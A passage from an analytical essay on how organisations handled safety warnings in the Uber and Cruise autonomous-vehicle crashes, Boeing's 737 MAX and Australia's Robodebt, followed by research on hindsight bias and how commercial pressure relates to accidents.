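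One car had driven along a pavement for several metres, and Miller wrote that the incident was "essentially ignored" until he spoke up. He added that at Waymo, where he had worked before, he would not have been surprised if such an incident had stopped the whole fleet for weeks. Packt reports that he proposed putting two people in every car, cutting the fleet by 85% and letting anyone on the project ground the fleet. The executives did not reply, according to Gizmodo, although Miller's superior told him the team would look into the matter.

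Miller's accident rate is hard to reconcile with the official count. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) quotes Miller as writing that a car was "damaged nearly every other day" in February and that Uber should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". Fortune (2017) reported that the fleet was already driving just over 20,000 miles a week in March 2017. Even if it drove no more than that over the next year, Miller's rate implies about 70 collisions. The NTSB found 37 crashes and incidents in Uber's records for about a year and a half. The Uber car hit something in only two of them, once after the operator had taken control.

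The official count covers only cars in autonomous mode, while Miller may have included damage that occurred under manual control. Uber's records may also have missed minor damage. So the email does not show that the software caused a collision every 15,000 miles.

Miller's other warnings do not depend on that rate. Nine operators kept their jobs after using phones, which supports his complaint about discipline, and the NTSB agreed that removing the second operator had made testing less safe. If the executives had grounded the fleet that week, the car would not have been driving in Tempe on 18 March, so their failure to do so passes the counterfactual test. But five days is a short time for a large company to act, and the warning may stand out more in hindsight than it did when it arrived.

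### Repairs, staff and decisions

The factors in the crash called for different remedies.

| Factor | What would have removed it | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing classifications and lost positions | Keeping earlier positions when the classification changes | Technical repair |
| No provision for jaywalkers | Allowing for people who cross anywhere | Technical repair |
| One-second pause in braking | Fewer false alarms, or tests slow enough to do without it | Technical repair or different decision |
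| Volvo's emergency braking off | New radar frequencies and a rule for conflicting commands | Technical repair |
| Only one operator | Keeping two people in each car | Different decision, and more operators or fewer cars |
| Recordings rarely reviewed | Regular checks with the existing cameras | Different decision, perhaps more supervisors |
| No safety division or plan | Safety managers with authority over testing | Different decision and more staff |
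| Tests at up to 45 mph | A lower limit until the software improved | Different decision |

The engineering view fits this case well. Uber's engineers completed the technical repairs within about nine months. Either the new software or Volvo's braking might have saved Herzberg, even if Vasquez had still been watching television. More engineers might have finished the repairs sooner. None of the repairs seems to have needed a scientific breakthrough, so Uber could have waited for them before testing on fast city roads.

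The organisational views also pass their test, because even with the software as it was on 18 March, a second operator, regular checks of the recordings or a 25 mph limit would each have made the death less likely. Uber could have changed these decisions much faster than its software; it stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash.

Teaching the software about jaywalkers helps only with that known problem, while an attentive second operator can also catch faults that the engineers have not yet discovered. A second operator is therefore especially valuable while the software is still under development, which is when Uber removed the role.

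### Why the operator took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The agency focused on Vasquez because she could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and Herzberg was then clearly visible under the streetlights. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

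But the NTSB also called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. According to the research it cites, people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had therefore based its main safeguard on a task that people do badly. If it had replaced Vasquez, the next operator would have faced the same long, uneventful trips with no second operator.

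Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice-chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He accused Uber's managers of automation complacency too, because they had stopped putting a second person in the car when testing seemed to be going well. This resembles what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

techyes' *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update* reports that Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In 2019 a prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Phone records and video tied Vasquez's conduct closely to the crash, but it would have been harder to hold any one manager criminally responsible for a series of company decisions.

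The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this kind of outcome, using earlier cases such as Three Mile Island. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

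Vasquez only partly fits the description. She had full control of the brakes, knew that Uber banned phones and chose to stream a show, so much of the blame was hers. But she had no control over the suppressed braking, the missing colleague or the neglected recordings. The description fits the legal outcome better than it fits her conduct, since she alone faced criminal charges for a crash that Uber's decisions had also helped cause.

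### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each car. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause, and its own software could now brake hard even if that would only soften an impact. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a safety department independent of the development teams and began a safety management system that it expected to complete by 2024. The NTSB concluded that the changes only began to address the failings behind the crash.

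Employees disagreed about how much had changed. In October 2018, 83% of those who answered an internal survey said the unit valued safety when developing its technology, and 82% felt able to report safety concerns without retaliation. But some of the ten current and former employees who spoke to Business Insider described a fear of speaking up, and pointed out that most of the senior managers from before the crash were still in charge. The survey is better evidence of what most staff thought, but it cannot show whether managers would act on a warning like Miller's.

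In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The sale came years before Uber had expected to finish its safety management system, so the full set of reforms was never properly tested under its management. Uber now relies on partnerships with other developers for its self-driving services (Uber, 2025).

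## Did decision-makers and regulators get the facts?

Seven executives and lawyers at Uber received a warning about unsafe testing five days before the Tempe crash, which left them little time to act. In other cases people had months or years, and the remedy depends on whether they lacked the facts, withheld them or ignored them. A company that does not know about a danger needs better tests, but if its managers already know, another test may only confirm it.

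Three cases are unusually well documented. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, flight-control software helped cause two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the Australian government used software to demand money from welfare recipients who did not owe it. Investigators read internal emails and messages in all three cases, so they could often establish what someone knew on a particular day. The Boeing and Australian software followed fixed rules instead of learning from data, which makes it easier to tell who understood the fault.

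### Why the Cruise car drove on

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane. An empty Cruise car in that lane hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She suffered serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

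Experts disagree over whether the Cruise car could have missed her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded in an analysis that Cruise (2024) made public that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) draws on the same data to argue that the car had time to stop. The woman landed 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres per second. If the brakes could slow it by 7 m/s², the stopping distance was

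8.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 4.8 metres

That left about 1.7 metres, which the car would cover in a fifth of a second. To avoid hitting her, the software had to recognise the danger and fully apply the brakes within that time. It sent the command to brake about half a second after she landed.

Almost five seconds before the impact, the software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could cross, but it did not check whether two other road users might collide. Adding that check is an engineering problem, and Exponent thought most human drivers would also have failed to avoid her.

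The car dragged the woman because Cruise's software misidentified where she had hit it. After a collision, the software selected a response based partly on where the car was struck. Just before this impact, the lidar sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, and it classified the collision as a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact of this kind was to pull over out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it kept driving to find somewhere to stop. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped sooner because a wheel was slipping against her legs and the software registered the unusual wheel speeds as a malfunction.

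Exponent found no broken part and no software fault in the narrow sense. The car did what it was designed to do, in a situation its designers had not planned for. Koopman argues that it should have waited for permission from Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona, who connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. The car could have waited without better sensors, so the decision to let it move off by itself passes the counterfactual test for an organisational cause. But there is no evidence that anyone at Cruise had foreseen the danger, so up to this point the problem was a lack of knowledge.

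### What Cruise's staff knew before they met regulators

Cruise's staff learned about the dragging quickly. All times below are on 3 October, the day after the crash, and come mostly from messages and meeting records.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:53 am | Cruise issues a press statement about the Nissan's role; its writers do not yet know about the dragging |
| 3:45 am | The director of systems integrity tells a channel of 77 staff that the car moved after the impact |
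| 6:00 am | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:28 am | Staff receive a 45-second video that shows it |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to change the press statement |
| 10:30 am | Cruise briefs NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator |
| 11:30 am | Cruise briefs California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues its permits |
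| 12:40 pm | Senior leaders decide not to ground the fleet |
| 1:40 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 3:30 pm | Cruise briefs San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials |

At the morning briefings, nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. But the engineer who played it was working from home over a poor internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. Two people at the NHTSA briefing recalled that he at one point paused the video at the impact, began taking questions and never restarted it.

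Some of those at the briefings understood what the regulators were missing. While preparing for the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel had described the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it, and someone later marked that answer "[Not discussed]". After the DMV briefing, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". The colleague and others could have called both agencies that afternoon, but nobody did.

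Other Cruise staff also went into the briefings uninformed. The chief legal officer said he attended the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. Two of the four staff who briefed the city officials first saw the full video in that meeting, and one said that seeing the car move again was like a "jolt of lightning". The connection worked this time, and the officials immediately asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, which Cruise's staff confirmed.

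The first two written reports omitted the dragging for more ordinary reasons. NHTSA requires a company to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise had a paralegal draft the first report. He said he did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who reviewed his draft did not add it. Before filing the second report, due within ten days of the crash, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news. One of them thought he was asking about the woman's medical condition and answered no, and Cruise told NHTSA that it had no updates. The dragging appeared only in the third report, in November, after General Motors, Cruise's owner, pressed for it.

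Reporting lines therefore explain part of the failure, as Hopkins would expect, but not why the people who did know stayed silent. They seem to have been preoccupied with the press. Early news stories had blamed Cruise for the whole accident without mentioning the Nissan, and one vice-president wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop on impact, hours after its leaders knew this was untrue. It also had a possible expansion at stake, because the head of the DMV was already due at its offices that day to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco. No message shows that anyone kept quiet to protect the expansion, though it gave them a reason to hope for an easy meeting.

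Cruise's leaders had the facts when they decided to keep the cars running. Safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick repair. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify it, given the cars' overall record, and Vogt called the accident an "edge case". Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, so it was defensible to judge that the fault would rarely matter, but the decision was harder to defend given what the car might do the next time someone was underneath it. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road until late October, after the DMV had suspended its permits, and recalled 950 of them in November.

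### The inquiry and the admission

The day after the suspension, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They blamed "poor leadership", mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But they concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead the regulators. One of their reasons was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which would have made little sense if it was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

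Quinn Emanuel was working jointly for Cruise and General Motors, the companies it was examining. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The lawyers did not interview any regulators, and they left the assessment of the cars' safety to others.

Messages show that the dragging was common knowledge inside Cruise by early morning, but the claim that Cruise tried to show the DMV the full video rests mainly on its own staff's memories. DMV officials insisted that they had not seen the end of the video, and one Cruise employee agreed with them. A search of the engineer's computer did not settle the question.

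The federal government later went further than Quinn Emanuel. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports. That November, the company admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that defers prosecution for three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

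The admission and the inquiry do not strictly contradict each other. In its own summary, Cruise applied the finding about intent to the spoken briefings, while the criminal charge concerned a written record. Companies also settle cases to end them. Even so, a company does not lightly admit to a crime its own lawyers found no proof of, and the inquiry's conclusion now looks too generous to Cruise.

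The fines were small compared with Cruise's other losses. Within three months, the company lost its California permits, its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the crash was not the only cause. But Cruise had spent most of the previous year off the road while Waymo grew.

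### How MCAS worked

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading.

For the MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines to a 1960s design and had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to lift the nose, so the aeroplane handled differently from earlier 737s. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

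The first version of MCAS acted only when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and the force of the manoeuvre were both high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where that force is too weak to serve as a signal, and therefore dropped the force condition. It also raised the limit on stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

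With these changes, a fault in one sensor was enough to set MCAS off, because MCAS read only one of the aeroplane's two angle sensors on each flight. If the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again after five seconds. On the Indonesian flight the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS acted more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

### Training costs and what Boeing kept back

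Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 because Airbus was already selling a more efficient rival. One of the MAX's selling points was that pilots of the older 737 could switch to it after a short computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aeroplane if regulators required simulator training. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to avoid anything that made the MAX seem new.

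The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published its final report on the MAX in 2020, found minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting. Staff had noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. This is unusually direct evidence for the incentive view because the people involved recorded their reason at the time.

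People inside Boeing had also seen signs of the danger. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

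The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about the simulator result, although no rule required it to. The engineers may not have believed they were hiding a deadly flaw. They thought of MCAS as one more way for a stabiliser to move by itself, a familiar emergency for which pilots memorise a procedure. They underestimated how confusing it would be for pilots who had never heard of MCAS and were facing several other alarms at once. Part of Boeing's failure was a misjudgement of risk of the kind Vaughan found at NASA.

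Concealment is easier to establish for pilot training. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX found out in a simulator that MCAS now operated at low speeds. He messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Boeing did not tell the FAA group that decides what pilots must learn about the change, and the group left MCAS out of its 2017 report on training for the MAX. Boeing also left MCAS out of the flight manuals.

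In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group, and accepted a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The Justice Department also acknowledged that other Boeing staff had told a different part of the FAA, the officials who certify that an aeroplane is airworthy, about the wider use of MCAS, but the group that needed this information for its decision did not have it.

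A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat, a role that resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Boeing's admission is therefore stronger evidence that the FAA group was misled than of what any one person intended.

The evidence on pressure is broader but less exact. The House committee obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey included no questions about MCAS. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, testified that he had urged his superiors in 2018 to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. An email written months before the first crash supports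 his testimony, but his warning was about the assembly of the aeroplanes, not their software.

After the first crash, the FAA knew the fault was dangerous. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already reminded pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Three months later the crew in Ethiopia cut the power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but they were flying too fast to turn it back by hand.

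### Robodebt

Boeing's engineers could disagree about how a pilot would react, but anyone could check the error in Australia's Robodebt scheme with a calculator.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records give income for the whole year. From 2015, the government's software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported, and they could not produce payslips that were often years old, the software calculated a debt. Officials had sometimes used averages before, but the scheme made them routine and removed most of the human checking.

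Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims a benefit for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the software uses that average to calculate that she received A$400 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she gets a bill for A$5,200 that she does not owe.

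The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had raised a legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services made the payments and wanted to run the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. In late 2014, lawyers and policy staff at Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. When the proposal went to the cabinet a few months later, it no longer mentioned averaging or any need to change the law.

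Further warnings had little effect. In 2017, members of a tribunal that hears welfare appeals began to rule against averaged debts. The government did not appeal or change its practice, and other recipients did not hear about the decisions because they were not public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the same year, but Holmes found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice. In August 2018, an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version, and the scheme ran for another 15 months, until the Solicitor-General's advice and a court case ended it.

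Holmes examined at length why senior officials stayed silent. The government expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, which it could not do without averaging. The secretary of Human Services, the department's most senior official, described the omission from the cabinet proposal as an oversight. Holmes concluded that the secretary had known the proposal was misleading and had kept quiet because the minister wanted the scheme. Holmes also found that the minister, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

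No document records the secretary's reasoning, so that conclusion is inferred from her seniority, the paperwork she had seen and her own testimony. The finding about the legal advice is much better supported, because the advice itself survives.

Staying silent did no visible harm to officials' careers while the scheme lasted. The secretary went on to lead two more departments, and left the public service only after Holmes had reported. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that she and 11 other current or former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer with decades of experience, did speak up. In 2017 she wrote to the secretary to explain that the department was raising false debts. She received a reply, but the scheme continued.

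The government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It cancelled the debts and repaid about A$751 million it had already collected. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025. Repayments and compensation total more than A$1.3 billion, about as much as the scheme was supposed to save. Some families told the commission that a debt notice had contributed to a relative's suicide.

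### What speaking up would have cost

The three cases differ in how many people knew, and in what they stood to lose by saying so.

| | Who knew | Who could have acted | Cost of speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | More than 100 staff within nine hours | Anyone at the briefings; for the fleet, its senior leaders | An awkward meeting, and perhaps a delay in expanding |
| 737 MAX | Engineers and test pilots, each of whom knew a part | Boeing's programme managers and the FAA | Simulator training, and $1 million on each Southwest aeroplane |
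| Robodebt | Government lawyers from 2014, and later senior officials | The departments' secretaries and ministers | The promised savings, and a minister's goodwill |

Missing knowledge explains why Cruise's car moved off, and part of why Boeing trusted pilots to cope with MCAS. It explains very little about Robodebt, where the government had the correct legal answer before it sent the first notice. It also doesn't explain what Cruise and Boeing told their regulators, because people at both companies already had the relevant facts.

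Most of these people faced only modest consequences for speaking up. Nobody at Cruise appears to have suffered for raising the dragging inside the company, where the news spread freely. The engineer who first noticed it told 77 colleagues in the middle of the night and offered to raise it again at the 6 am meeting. A few hours later, he met with NHTSA and did not mention it. A habit of answering only the questions regulators asked, in a company that saw them as opponents, explains the messages better than fear of dismissal does, which supports the culture view.

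At Boeing and in the Australian government, the incentives were stronger and lasted longer. Boeing's technical pilots had to win approval for a short training course, and admitting that MCAS had changed would have put that approval at risk. A welfare official who insisted on the legal advice would have had to tell a minister that the savings he expected did not exist. Career concerns can explain why both groups kept quiet. The organisations ultimately gained nothing, since the two crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than any discount for Southwest. But those losses came years later, and shareholders bore most of them.

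Hindsight makes all these warnings seem clearer than they were. An investigator searching 205,000 documents for one fact will find it, while an engineer in 2015 saw one email about a sensor among hundreds about other parts of the aeroplane. This excuses the Boeing engineers more than it does the others, because Cruise's staff had discussed the dragging that same morning and Australia's lawyers had been asked exactly the question that mattered.

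Regulators were partly responsible too. The FAA kept the MAX flying despite its own estimate of future crashes, and the Ombudsman's office accepted assurances that it could have checked by asking for the original advice. California's DMV did better, partly through luck. Cruise had shown its video to several government agencies on the same day, and another agency told the DMV about the dragging. A company can keep a fact from a regulator for much longer if it briefs only that regulator, over a bad connection.

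## Does commercial pressure measurably reduce safety?

Investigators read the emails of Cruise, Boeing and the Australian government because something had gone badly wrong. Companies that have had no disaster also have emails about rushed work and ignored objections, but nobody publishes them. Suppose 10 companies out of 1,000 have a serious accident, and investigators find that all 10 had been rushing. Their reports would be the same however many of the other 990 companies also rushed, but that number affects what we can conclude. If 490 of them rushed, the accident rate was 2% among companies that rushed and zero among the 500 that did not, so rushing looks dangerous. If 980 rushed, only 10 companies did not, too few for their clean record to mean much.

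### Why an inquiry can always find a bad culture

Hindsight bias makes past events look more predictable than they were, partly because people more easily recall what fits the outcome (Roese and Vohs, *Hindsight Bias*, 2012). People also look for a story that explains the event, and when one comes easily, they mistake that ease for a sign that the event was likely all along.

The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing which had happened, and in one group they gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Others read the same passage with an added last line saying that Britain had won, and they put the chance at 57%. Fischhoff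 made 24 such comparisons, some with false outcomes, and in every one, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The relative rise was largest for unlikely outcomes, which matters for disasters because they are usually unlikely.

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was. Among Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed Britain had won rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Accident investigators face the same problem. Any large company's files contain staffing complaints, waived rules and signs of hurried managers, and knowing about the accident influences which of these an investigator notices. Trying to ignore the outcome does not solve the problem. When Fischhoff asked other students to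 answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated how likely they would have thought it was.

Knowing the outcome also affects blame. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three invented hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and changed only what happened to the patient. Participants held the staff slightly more responsible when the patient died than when the patient suffered little or no harm (3.25 against 2.99 on a five-point scale). The share of healthcare workers who recommended a punitive measure rose from 13% to 25%. Patient-safety experts also showed the bias, but less strongly. However, participants rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, whatever happened to the patient. They had all read an investigator's explanation, which may make almost any incident look avoidable.

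Knowing how a case turned out can change a supervisor's mark enough to decide whether a trainee passes. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors marked the same diagnostic decisions out of 10. The average mark was 6.3 when the patient did well and 5.3 when the patient did badly, and a mark of 5 or below counted as insufficient.

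Emails written at the time offer partial protection against hindsight bias. They can prove that a Cruise lawyer knew about the dragging on a particular morning, but they cannot prove that Cruise's culture was worse than its rivals', because an investigator chose them from thousands of others. To show that, researchers need to measure commercial pressure in the same way at every company, including those that had no accidents, and decide beforehand what counts as harm.

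### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines suit such research because crashes are hard to hide and flights are easy to count. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose measured financial pressure by each airline's operating margin, the share of its revenue left as profit before interest and tax. Rose used the previous year's margin so that the cost of an accident could not have reduced it.

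In Rose's model, the expected number of accidents is

accidents = departures × e^(*b* × margin + other factors)

The other factors include average flight length, experience, foreign flights, flying in Alaska and the year. Rose estimated *b* at −0.969. A typical difference in margin between airlines or years (one standard deviation) was 7.6 percentage points, and 0.969 × 0.076 is about 0.074. An airline with a margin that much higher would have about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise. If profits made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in 14.

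When Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, the link between profit and safety became stronger and more precise. This is evidence against the explanation that some airlines are always well run, and so both make money and avoid crashes, while others are always badly run. A new management team that improved both profit and safety could still produce the pattern without profit itself affecting safety.

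The link between margins and safety seems to depend on an airline's size. In the comparison of airlines with their own averages, the same rise in margin goes with about 21% fewer accidents at small airlines, 14% fewer at medium ones and 5% fewer at large ones. The figure for large airlines is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and there are too few accidents to prove that the three groups differ. Rose therefore also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident and are far more common. Between 1981 and 1986, one extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but with slightly more at large ones.

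Incident reports are also an imperfect measure of safety because airlines file them themselves. International flights had at most 5% of the reported incidents that Rose's model would predict for similar domestic flights. Rose suspects that airlines reported a smaller share of incidents abroad, where the FAA was less likely to find out. A careful airline may also look worse than a careless one because it reports more.

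Rose suggests that large airlines may have had less freedom to cut safety spending because the FAA watched them more closely, or may have been able to borrow more easily in a bad year. Rose also found no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 and let them compete on price. Any added danger therefore came from particular airlines being short of money rather than from competition itself.

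Brigham Young University reports that a later study by its researcher Peter Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Accidents were therefore most likely at airlines close to their goal, where a small saving could decide whether they met it. Rose could not have detected this pattern with a formula that only allows accidents to rise or fall steadily with profit. But the two studies conflict over airlines that are losing a great deal of money, which should be dangerous according to Rose and fairly safe according to Madsen.

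### Earnings targets

Madsen's result has a close parallel outside aviation. Stock market analysts forecast companies' earnings, and investors can punish even a narrow miss. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary by the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell by 22% when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent.

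In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that had met or narrowly beaten their earnings forecast than at those that had missed it or beaten it comfortably. They matched company accounts to injury records that individual workplaces had filed with the US workplace safety agency. The sample contained 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to the researchers' own description, reposted by Metroforensics (2017).

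Injuries rose alongside heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. This is the trade-off in the multitask model, where rewarding measurable work draws effort away from other work. A surge in orders could also explain part of the rise, by making staff busier and lifting profits just over the forecast. But then companies that beat the forecast comfortably should have had at least as many injuries, since many of them presumably had an even bigger surge. The comparison probably also understates the effect, because companies that strained to meet the forecast and failed are counted in the group with fewer injuries.

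The link was weaker where injuries were harder for managers to overlook: in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where unions were weak and the company's own governance was poor. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. Attention from investors is therefore not harmful in itself. Analysts can set targets that tempt managers to neglect safety, but they can also notice when managers do.

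### Chief executives' stock options

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Suppose a chief executive holds options to buy at $50. A cautious plan is certain to take the share price to $55, making each option worth $5. A risky plan has an even chance of taking the price to $80 or $20. Each option would then be worth either $30 or nothing, which averages $15, so the chief executive gains on average by choosing the risky plan. Shareholders lose on average, because their shares would be worth $50 instead of $55.

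Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind* that people usually assume chief executives are too cautious, because they can lose their income, reputation and job if a project fails. Boards offer them stock options partly to encourage them to take more risks. The question is whether options also lead them to take more risks with product safety.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found that companies that paid their chief executives more in options were later more likely to recall a product, and recalled products more often. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to an article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If that is a relative increase, a 10% chance of a recall would become 13.5%. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, perhaps because they had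 more to lose than the options.

The main weakness is that boards do not grant stock options at random. A company launching many new products may grant more options because it wants a bold chief executive, and it would also have more products to recall. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a company can avoid one by concealing a defect. The result is therefore suggestive, but weaker evidence than Rose's comparison of each airline with itself over time.

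### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline is easier to study than a company's general mood because its date is on record. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which in return aims to decide on applications within a fixed time. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe warning on the label, compared with drugs approved at other times.

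Very few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate of 5.5 had a wide range, from 1.3 to 27.8. The agency's staff also objected that the data contained errors. The researchers corrected them and maintained that the pattern remained, but the original ratios are best treated as an unreliable first estimate. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a fuller analysis, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

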